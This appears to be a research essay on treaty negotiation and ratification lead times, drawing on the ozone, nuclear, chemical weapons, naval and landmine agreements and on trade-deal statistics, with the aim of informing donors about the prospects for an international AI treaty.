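The ozone negotiations took almost seven years from the first session in Stockholm to entry into force, longer than the four and a half years the Non-Proliferation Treaty took from the superpowers' drafts. The Montreal Protocol looks exceptionally fast only if the count starts in December 1986, which leaves out three years in which many of the same governments had argued over earlier drafts. A count from 1974 is too long, because nobody was negotiating a treaty then. By any of these counts, the protocol was much quicker than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

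### Why nine months were enough

The Vienna Convention, a framework treaty, saved time because governments had already agreed in it on their general aims and on how to adopt protocols. They also didn't wait for it to become binding before negotiating the Montreal Protocol. Only seven states had ratified the convention when the protocol talks opened, and it entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol.

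A framework doesn't guarantee speed, though. Governments used the same design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, judged that their efforts to control warming had so far failed. He attributes much of the difference in results to differences between the two problems. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and CFCs were a small part of the world economy, while greenhouse gases come from energy, farming, transport and most other things people do.

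Having so few producers also made the limits easier to check. At the first protocol session, Canada proposed national limits on emissions. Another delegation replied that countries would need many new laws to track the CFCs inside manufactured goods, and that regulating production would be more practical if the matter was urgent. The treaty limits production and consumption, where consumption is roughly production plus imports minus exports. Governments report their own figures, and negotiators didn't have to agree on letting foreign inspectors into factories, which had taken up years in the weapons talks.

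Substitutes for CFCs were less widely available in 1987 than people often say. Companies could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, and many had done so, but refrigeration was harder. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology (Benedick, 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). The industry did have a head start on research. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont, the largest producer, had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before there was a treaty.

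DuPont also came out in favour of international limits that year. In September 1986, three months before the talks opened, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs did the same. They had commercial reasons as well as scientific ones. The spray-can ban had put American producers at a disadvantage against Europeans, and an international agreement would limit their competitors too. They also faced a legal threat, because the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate CFCs without conclusive proof of harm. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, the State Department feared that if the talks failed, the courts would force the agency to impose cuts on American companies alone.

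Even with these advantages, the United States nearly changed its position. In early 1987 several departments, led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, questioned again whether the science justified controls, and they opposed any cut beyond 20%. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the costs. It also thought a further 30% cut was worthwhile. On 18 June Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. About a week later he approved every option that the State Department and the environmental agency had recommended. The National Security Archive calls his reasons "something of a mystery", and suggests that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in his administration. If Reagan had sided with Hodel,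 the talks might well have taken longer or produced a weaker treaty. One treaty negotiated in nine months is therefore poor evidence that the next one with similar advantages would be as quick.

The negotiators also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Four years after the treaty took effect, members would begin to ban imports of products containing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Within five years, they would decide whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. These terms gave importers and exporters a reason to want their governments to join, and reduced the risk that production would move abroad.

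These trade measures did not persuade every country. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". India and China delayed ratifying because of the cost of substitutes, as EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* recounts, and reluctant developing countries joined only after richer ones created a fund to help pay for the change. The fund dates from the London meeting of June 1990. The 1987 talks were quick partly because negotiators left this dispute for later. Ratification became universal in 2009, according to Kummer Peiry's *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (2021).

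### Did the ozone hole cause the agreement?

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. The protocol followed a little over two years later, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes it as "spurred on" by the discovery.

The discovery of the ozone hole can't have started the process, because governments had been negotiating since 1982. They had a draft protocol by January 1985, and two months before the British paper appeared, they had set 1987 as the target for adopting the protocol. The discovery didn't settle the science either. Benedick recalled that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Militello concluded that the British team's research had a negligible effect on the negotiations.

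"Negligible" is probably too strong a word for the ozone hole's influence. In his speech opening the protocol talks, William Mansfield, UNEP's deputy head, said that nobody could definitely attribute the hole to changes in atmospheric chemistry, but he also listed it among the events that had made the question more urgent (*Opening Statement*, 1986). At the same session, Argentina's delegate said his country was worried about ozone loss so close to its southern tip (UNEP, *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1986). Grundmann argues that the image of a hole, which nobody had expected, focused policymakers' attention in a way that gradual thinning had not.

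Mansfield spoke before anyone knew how the talks would end, whereas Benedick gave his account eighteen years later and wanted to show that governments had acted on theory without waiting for proof. Both accounts are consistent with the ozone hole having had a modest effect. It probably made delegates more willing to finish work they had already scheduled, and it may have made the limits stricter, but there is no good way to measure by how much.

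The evidence had a clearer effect after the signing. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well. Benedick says the report established beyond dispute that CFCs were responsible, though Grundmann reads it as showing agreement about the decline but not about its causes. Either way, the models behind the 1987 limits had underestimated the damage, and governments soon wanted stricter limits.

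### How the limits tightened, and what "lead time" should measure

Governments could make the existing limits stricter without negotiating a new treaty. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties could change the size and timing of the cuts by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote of parties accounting for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it, and normally took effect six months after the official notice went out. Cancelling the planned 50% cut required two thirds of the votes and two thirds of consumption. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

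The parties used this power at their London meeting in June 1990, eighteen months after the treaty took effect, to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. These changes took effect in March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). In 1992, after another worrying scientific assessment, 56 countries largely agreed on a proposal to bring the date forward to the end of 1995 (India Environment Portal, *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row*, 1992), and the parties adopted it that November. Developing countries had until 2010, ten years after the London deadline. The treaty originally covered eight chemicals and now covers more than ninety. Production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by 99%, according to *The global search and commercialization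 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

The voting rule explains why the changes took effect quickly, but not why governments could agree on them. Falkner argues that companies largely set the pace, because governments would commit only to cuts that industry showed it could make. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of one important refrigerant substitute before 1993. A year later DuPont said production would begin by the end of 1990. Benedick emphasises the treaty's influence on companies, which it assured that research on substitutes would be profitable. The dates support both accounts, since DuPont restarted its research before the treaty but spent far more on it afterwards, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

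Starting with a weak agreement can also backfire. During the dispute in Washington, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency argued that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because people would think governments had done enough. The 50% cut didn't have that effect, perhaps because the alarming measurements arrived within months and the treaty already required regular scientific reviews.

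A single lead time is therefore misleading for a treaty designed to change. Companies responded well before the first limit applied. Within months of the signing, competing producers had begun to pool their safety tests of substitutes, and several hundred industry representatives had attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. If only a complete phase-out counted as success, the end point would be much later, at 1996 for industrialised countries and 2010 for the rest. The lead time that matters to a donor still ends when the treaty first changes behavior, but a treaty like this one also needs a measure of how long each later tightening takes. In the ozone case, companies changed course about six years after negotiations began, and the first major tightening, at London, came less than three years after the signing.

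The early, weak limits were useful partly because ozone loss builds up gradually, which gave governments time to tighten them. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades, so each tonne that companies didn't release reduced later damage. A weak agreement would be much less useful against a danger that could do most of its harm before governments revised it.

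## Are these four treaties typical?

The Chemical Weapons Convention took unusually long from the start of formal talks, but the other three regimes did not. Governments agreed the texts of the IAEA's Statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol in less than three years each, about as long as an ordinary trade agreement takes. Most researchers who measure these times, however, study only completed agreements. Talks that collapse are harder to find in the records, and they matter just as much to someone deciding whether to fund the next attempt.

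### How long negotiations take

Trade agreements offer the best data, because governments have signed hundreds of them and usually announce when talks begin and end. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) covers 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Governments took an average of 28 months to get from announcing that they would negotiate to announcing a deal.

In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) found a similar average of 912 days (two and a half years) for 198 trade negotiations after 1990. They counted to the signing, which can come some months after the deal is reached. A few very long negotiations raise that average, and the median was only about 645 days (21 months). South Korea and Australia took nearly 14 years, while India and Sri Lanka took 26 days.

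To find out what makes talks longer, Moser and Rose used a Cox hazard model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts, such as a patient's survival after treatment. The hazard here is the chance that talks still under way will produce a deal in the next short period, say the next month. The formula is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …).

The baseline hazard *h*₀(*t*) can rise or fall as the talks go on, and researchers don't have to assume a shape for it. Each *x* is a feature of the negotiation, such as the number of countries, and its coefficient *β* measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard. A negative coefficient means that talks go more slowly as *x* increases.

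For talks between countries from different regions of the world, the coefficient was −0.687. Since exp(−0.687) is about 0.5, these talks had about half the chance of finishing in any given month as talks within one region. If two countries in the same region had a constant 4% chance of reaching a deal each month, they would wait 25 months on average. Two otherwise similar countries in different regions would have a 2% chance each month and would wait 50 months on average.

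Talks also took longer when more countries took part. Each doubling of the number of countries cut the monthly chance of a deal by about 36%, so sixteen countries were roughly a quarter as likely as two to reach a deal in a given month. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, while population made no measurable difference.

This result fits the nuclear and ozone talks poorly. By the trade formula, the 82 states at the conference on the IAEA's Statute should have been less than a tenth as likely as two states to finish in any given month, yet they finished within about a month. Twelve states had already settled nearly all of the text before the conference, so the number of governments that bargain may matter more than the number that sign.

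Moser and Rose also listed the rounds of worldwide trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) later took over. Rounds with more countries generally took longer. The shortest, in 1949, involved 13 countries and took 4 months. A round in the 1960s took 62 countries 37 months, one in the 1970s took 102 countries 74 months, and the longest completed round, which began in 1986, took 91 months. There were exceptions, as 38 countries finished in 7 months in 1951, while the next round took 16 months with only 26. Governments also added harder subjects, such as services and patents, as membership grew, so we can't use these eight rounds to separate the effect of more countries from the effect of a longer agenda.

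The regional agreements give some evidence that the agenda itself affects how long a treaty takes. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that deeper agreements, which cover domestic policy as well as tariffs, tend to take longer to negotiate and ratify. Lechner and Wüthrich found that democracies generally finished trade talks sooner than autocracies, perhaps because elected leaders want results before the next election. But this advantage disappeared when an agreement required new commitments on about a fifth or more of the provisions they compared.

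Lechner and Wüthrich's estimates also imply that trade talks took roughly 60% longer if at least one country was signing its first trade agreement. That is a reason to expect the first agreement in a new field to be slow. The comparison is imperfect, because a country negotiating its first trade agreement can copy other countries' texts, while the first negotiators in a new field have no earlier agreements in that field to copy.

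Two studies look beyond trade. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Governments bargained twice as long over agreements with no expiry date as over those that had one or were otherwise meant to be short. Bearce and his colleagues favour the explanation that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades. Of the four treaties, the NPT had an initial term of 25 years, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, and the Chemical Weapons Convention never had an end date.

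Bearce and colleagues suggest that negotiators in a hurry could include an expiry date and accept a less durable agreement. An expiry date might save less time than their comparison implies, because governments may choose short-lived agreements mainly for subjects on which they already agree.

The other study, Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011), covers 168 agreements and examines, among other things, who made the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation did, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter. The security talks may have taken longer because such organisations end up with the security problems that governments have been unable to settle among themselves, rather than because the organisations slow the talks down.

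### How long ratification takes

The wait for ratification is often longer than the negotiation. According to the World Economic Forum's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take to agree?* (2016), the United States took an average of a year and a half to agree 20 bilateral trade deals, and more than three and a half years from the start of talks to put them into effect.

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied 61 environmental treaties from 1972 onwards. On average, a treaty bound a given European country 4.2 years after adoption. The average for Nordic countries was 3.5 years. An earlier study by Bertram Spector of 33 environmental agreements over seven decades found an average of 5.8 years, with longer delays for more complex agreements.

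Treaties on other subjects have had similar waits. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 29 intellectual property treaties, which took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force, and 21 other agreements, which took a median of 1.9 years. The intellectual property treaties typically needed only 5 ratifications and the other agreements 20, so a higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait.

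The table sets the four regimes beside these larger samples, in years. The figures for the samples are averages unless marked as medians.

| Agreements | Start of formal talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | about 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 88 trade agreements (Moser and Rose) | 2.3 | – |
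| 198 trade agreements (Lechner and Wüthrich) | 2.5 (median 1.8) | – |
| 61 environmental treaties (Korula) | – | 4.2 |
| 29 intellectual property treaties (Knowledge Ecology International) | – | 4.1 (median 3.6) |
| 21 other agreements (Knowledge Ecology International) | – | 3.4 (median 1.9) |

The comparison is rough because Korula's average includes countries that joined a treaty after it had taken effect for others, which makes it longer than the time the treaty itself took to enter into force, and because the Montreal Protocol figure covers only the final talks. Still, nothing in the table suggests that these four regimes are generally slower than other agreements. Once governments had a text, three of the four entered into force faster than the averages for the larger samples.

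*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long states took to join weapons treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join if a treaty had stronger obligations or if they were in a rivalry with another state. They were faster to join if a treaty had precise terms or delegated more, for example by having an independent body interpret or enforce the rules.

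Some states sign and never ratify. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues looked for the reasons in *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), using an Uppsala University database of 128 arms control agreements. They compared treaties by the number of verification methods, whether they had procedures for disputes and violations, and whether they had two parties or many. None of these features explained the share of signatories that had not ratified. Treaties with more verification methods had a slightly smaller share, but the relationship was weak.

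This doesn't contradict Onderco and Vignoli, because the share of states that haven't ratified is a different measure from how long the others took. The Uppsala result is also preliminary, since the team produced it at a two-day research event. Still, both studies count against the idea that strict inspections put governments off ratifying. Inspections may put governments off earlier, when they are deciding whether to sign.

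Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains more. The United States needs two thirds of its Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The country signed the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales, but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced the withdrawal of its signature. A longer wait leaves more time for a new government to take office and drop what its predecessor signed.

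### Verified agreements have become rare

All four regimes took effect between 1957 and 1997, and the period since has been very different. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the Uppsala database, sorts the agreements by how compliance is checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

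The average lead time of past treaties can't show a change like this. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have the same lead time whether governments had later made twenty more treaties like it or none. Someone who used the treaties of the 1990s to predict the following decade would have been badly wrong, even if they had measured those treaties accurately.

It is less clear why verified agreements became rare. Wan and colleagues think they require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that this combination ended with the optimism that followed the Cold War. In *Enemies in Agreement*, political scientist Jane Vaynman gives more weight to uncertainty. She argues that rivals who expect each other to cheat sign nothing, but that political upheaval in one country can make the other unsure enough of this expectation to try a deal with strict monitoring. She cites the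 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which American officials negotiated while arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

If Vaynman is right, a verified agreement could become possible while relations still look poor. That would make its date harder to forecast, because political upheavals are themselves hard to predict.

### The talks that never finished

A list of treaties leaves out the attempts that failed. The four regimes are famous partly because they succeeded, and most of the larger samples also omit failed attempts. Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed, and Korula included only treaties that had entered into force by 1992.

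Korula left out the Law of the Sea Convention, a treaty on the use of the oceans, because it had not yet taken effect. Governments adopted it in 1982, and it took effect twelve years later, in 1994. More generally, the cut-off date favours treaties that take effect quickly, because a treaty adopted in 1990 could enter the sample only if it took effect within two years.

Three other well-known efforts have no completion date. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, governments gave up on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Doha Round of world trade talks opened in November 2001, and the WTO's members have never concluded it.

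None of these efforts was a complete waste. The test-ban treaty's sensors work, and the Progressive Policy Institute (2022) lists two smaller agreements that WTO members reached after the Doha Round began, on customs procedures in 2013 and on fishing subsidies in 2022. But the original goals have no lead time to record, so anyone measuring lead times would probably leave these cases out.

In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) used press releases, archived web pages and leaked diplomatic cables to try to list every preferential trade agreement that the United States or Canada began negotiating between 1980 and 2020, including those that failed. She counted a negotiation as failed if the parties hadn't met for at least 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12. By this rule, 46% failed.

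The failed talks lasted at least 1,942 months in total, or roughly five years each, while the median time to negotiate an agreement in the same data was 18 months. Talks often ended because of a change of leader, or because the growing number of agreements already in place meant the countries lost less by abandoning one more. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) found a lower failure rate, 33%, for the two countries' bilateral investment treaties.

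Because many talks fail, the average length of finished talks overstates how quickly a new negotiation is likely to produce an agreement. Half of the finished trade talks in Lechner and Wüthrich's data took less than about 21 months. If the failure rate Konken found also held in the rest of the world, only about 27% of the trade talks that governments open would produce an agreement in that time.

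The choice of cases can make treaty lead times look shorter or longer than is typical, as an invented example shows. Suppose governments open twelve negotiations in the same year and a researcher looks back at them twenty years later. Six dealt with modest subjects and finished after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 years. The other six aimed at major global treaties. Three finished, after 8, 12 and 16 years, and three are still going on.

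| Negotiations counted | Number | Median time in years | Finished within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished talks | 9 | 3 | 78% |
| All talks | 12 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Finished major treaties | 3 | 12 | 33% |
| All major treaties | 6 | over 18 | 17% |

If the researcher drops the unfinished talks, the median falls from 5.5 years to 3, and waiting times look too short. If she studies only the major treaties that succeeded, the median rises to 12, and waiting times look too long. The 12-year figure would mislead a government that wants a quick agreement on a narrow subject. It would also mislead a government that wants another major treaty, because half of the attempts at major treaties in the example haven't succeeded.

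The median in the last row can only be "over 18" because nobody yet knows how long the unfinished talks, which statisticians call censored cases, will last. A Cox model can use these cases, since every further year without a deal is evidence that the hazard is low. Moser and Rose chose a suitable method, but their sample included no unfinished talks.

The four regimes belong in the third row. They are ambitious treaties, and the trade data are strong evidence against concluding from them that modest agreements also take decades. Governments have also reached some security agreements within months. But for a global treaty with inspections, the four cases are more likely to understate the wait than overstate it, because they leave out efforts like the bioweapons protocol. We can't tell by how much without a list of every serious attempt, including those that governments abandoned before they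 had a draft.

Even a list like that would leave out rivals who never opened talks. Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, not many more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this rarity with a bargaining model in which one state might build weapons and another wants to check that it doesn't. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, or the first state will cheat. But it must not reveal so much that the second state gains a large military advantage, or that state will attack or demand better terms. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states can't make a stable deal.

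Their historical cases fit this account fairly well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could monitor by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

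In situations like these, more years of negotiation don't help until someone finds a less revealing way to check compliance or the political relationship changes, so an average lead time is of little use to a donor. Research on verification could still be valuable, since a better method might make a deal possible.

A donor has to account for the chance of failure separately from the delay. A treaty project that would take ten years might have a 60% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If only half of such projects ever succeed, the chance of a treaty in time drops to 30%. The risk of failure makes treaty work less promising even if AI arrives slowly, so it doesn't support the claim that such work pays off only in that case. But it does give donors a reason to compare treaty work with other governance work, and to ask what a failed attempt would leave behind.

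## Why were some agreements reached within months?

Governments adopted a treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. Both were quick because officials had done much of the work beforehand and because governments dropped what they couldn't agree on. Agreements on warships, landmines, cluster munitions and long-range nuclear weapons were reached fairly quickly for similar reasons, though no sudden disaster prompted them.

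### Chernobyl and the guidelines that came before it

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to call a meeting of experts to draft two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping a country after it has had one. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's official record, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force a month later.

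The experts started from drafts by the IAEA's staff, who had a lot of earlier work to draw on. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces this work back to 1959, when the agency first planned how to help members after an accident. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements. From 1977, several European countries signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance.

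The most direct predecessors were two sets of non-binding IAEA guidelines. INFCIRC/310 (1984) covered emergency assistance. INFCIRC/321 (1985) covered which accidents countries should report, joint planning between neighbours, and the information they should exchange when radioactive material crosses a border. Austria's delegate recalled that two expert groups had been assigned to work on such guidelines in 1982, and said that turning them into draft conventions had taken considerable political will.

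That will had been missing for years. The United States had proposed agreements of this kind in 1981, and its delegate told the Vienna meeting that other countries had not been ready for them until the last few months. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had not persuaded them. The lead time to an adopted text was therefore five years counted from the American proposal, or five months counted from Chernobyl.

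Most of the argument in Vienna was about nuclear weapons, and the guidelines were little help with that. Many delegations wanted countries to report every accident that could affect their neighbours, including accidents with weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even implicit references to weapons. The chairman then found a compromise, an article under which states "may" report other accidents. According to Szasz's note in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986), all five nuclear powers later said they would report such accidents voluntarily.

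The experts left other questions open. A country must report an accident if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", but the experts did not define that phrase, and Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained about it. Argentina's delegate said the text did not reflect all the recommendations in INFCIRC/321. He also regretted the loss of a proposed article requiring affected countries to share their contamination measurements.

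It is hard to tell how much time the guidelines saved, because the staff might have managed to write a draft without them. The convention has only 17 articles and no inspections, and the staff had two months to prepare for the meeting. The convention also took effect quickly because it needed the consent of only three states, a number Argentina thought worryingly low.

### The test ban talks of 1963

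Governments had been trying to ban nuclear tests since May 1955, when the Soviet Union included the idea in its disarmament proposals. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two complete draft treaties in Geneva. The first would have banned all tests and set up an international commission, a network of detection stations and a yearly quota of inspections. The second would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

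The American delegate, Arthur Dean, said the next day that the narrower treaty would need no international verification machinery and "would not take long to negotiate" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting*, 1962). The negotiation was short, as he predicted, but it did not begin for almost eleven months.

When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections and withdrew an earlier offer of two or three. The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, they stated for the record that they preferred a complete ban and accepted the narrower one as a first step.

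Three days later the negotiators were going through the previous August's draft article by article, as Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. The Americans were ready to trade an article containing exceptions to the ban for a right to withdraw. The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The official American history reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes the speed to years of earlier discussion, which had narrowed the disagreements. That explains why the final negotiations took only ten days, but not why they took place in July 1963. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, by getting as many other countries as possible to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, two months after the draft was ready, may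 also have made both sides keener on a deal.

The same two governments also presented a draft for a complete ban that day, which they had prepared in much more detail. It failed because it required inspections on Soviet territory. Underground tests continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

### Warships: success in 1922 and failure in 1927

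In mid-July 1921, President Warren Harding invited the main naval powers to a conference. It opened in Washington on 12 November and ended on 6 February 1922 with an agreement to limit the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The delegates had no draft treaty to start from, but the Americans had spent four months working on a plan.

The first American attempts were poor. The General Board, a group of senior naval officers, proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, objected that this would increase the American fleet. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* describes how Roosevelt and an adviser, William Pratt, decided to base the limits on the strength of the existing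 fleets instead. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented their plan at the first session. The battle fleets would stop growing and eventually shrink to 535,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, about half what the Board had wanted, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991).

The countries at the conference still had to bargain. Japan kept a new battleship that the plan would have scrapped, and it got Britain and the United States to promise not to fortify many of their Pacific possessions. A separate pact replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had worried the Americans. Britain wanted to abolish submarines and France would not accept the proposed limits on them, so the treaty did not limit how many submarines each country could have. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number.

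A race to build cruisers followed, and in June 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva to stop it. The Americans were arguably better prepared than in 1921. They could build on an existing treaty, the General Board's advice was close to what the president could accept, and they again presented a plan on the first day. But Britain wanted at least seventy cruisers, or about 600,000 tons, twice what the Board had recommended. The talks collapsed after six weeks.

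Technical work may have helped the next attempt succeed. In 1929 American officials developed a "yardstick" for comparing cruisers of different sizes, ages and guns, so that the two navies could be equal without having identical ships. Admiral Hilary Jones, for example, valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch one. Braisted credits the idea with bringing the two sides back to negotiations and then to an agreement, though the United States also had a new president by then.

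### Landmines, cluster munitions and New START

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties came from governments that had lost patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum where decisions need consensus. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Herby and Maslen, 1998) reports that a review of that convention ended in May 1996 without a ban on landmines, although more than 40 states already supported one. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997.

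Axworthy's deadline was less reckless than it looked, because work on a ban had already begun. Campaigners had been working for one since 1992. Austria's delegates brought a first draft to the meeting where he spoke and sent it to governments around the world the next month (United Nations, 2010). Governments adopted the text on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, 14 months after the challenge (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*). The United States joined the final talks late and left before they ended. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that this caused a fuss but did not substantively change the text.

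Ten years later Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Governments had been trying to negotiate a protocol on them since the early 2000s, but by 2006 that effort was clearly failing. In February 2007, 46 states committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted one in May 2008, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' website. Wan and colleagues note that, unlike the older forum, this process had a goal agreed in advance, a deadline, voting and the participation of campaign groups. Voting meant no single state could block the treaty.

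The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster munitions ban has still damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons, but Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly.

Of these agreements, only New START had regular inspections. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev ordered negotiations in April 2009 and signed the treaty a year later. Their negotiators could adapt the inspections and data exchanges of the first START treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991. They also had a deadline, the old treaty's expiry in December 2009, which they missed by four months.

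### When should the count start?

The table gives each agreement's lead time to an agreed text, from a late starting point and from an earlier one.

| Agreement | From a late starting point | From an earlier starting point | Regular inspections | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification, 1986 | 5 months (Chernobyl) | 5 years (American proposal) | No | Compulsory reports of weapons accidents |
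| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 10 days (Moscow talks open) | 8 years (Soviet proposal) | No | Underground tests, France, China |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months (conference opens) | 7 months (invitations) | No | Numbers of submarines and cruisers |
| Landmines, 1997 | 11 months (Axworthy's challenge) | 5 years (campaign begins) | No | United States, Russia, China |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 15 months (Oslo declaration) | Several years (first attempt at a protocol) | No | United States, Russia, China |
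| New START, 2010 | 1 year (presidents' decision) | 28 years (first START talks) | Yes | Shorter-range nuclear weapons |

These cases suggest an objection to the argument from lead times. Treaty work funded now may not need ten uninterrupted years before transformative AI arrives to be useful. Drafts, technical methods and trained people can be kept ready until a policy window opens, and governments may then need only months to reach an agreement. The Montreal Protocol also fits this account, since its negotiators already had a much-revised draft when the final talks opened.

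On this view the value of preparation is roughly

*V* × *w* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *V* is the value of an agreement and *w* is the probability that a window opens early enough before transformative AI. The chance of an agreement in that window is *p*₁ with preparation and *p*₀ without it. If *w* is 30% and preparation raises the chance from 10% to 20%, it is worth 3% of *V*. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that a fast world doesn't automatically make preparation worthless. It lowers *w*, perhaps by a lot, and leaves less time to build the stock.

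The formula also shows how preparation can fail. Governments might reach the same agreement without the preparation, or refuse to agree despite it. The stock of prepared work can also go out of date, which seems a bigger risk for AI than for battleships.

The objection is limited because none of the six agreements shows that governments can invent an inspection system and agree to it within months of a shock. Five did without regular inspections (see the inspections column), and New START inherited most of its methods from an earlier treaty. If an AI treaty needs inspections, the work on verification has to come first.

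### Leicht's case against waiting for a window

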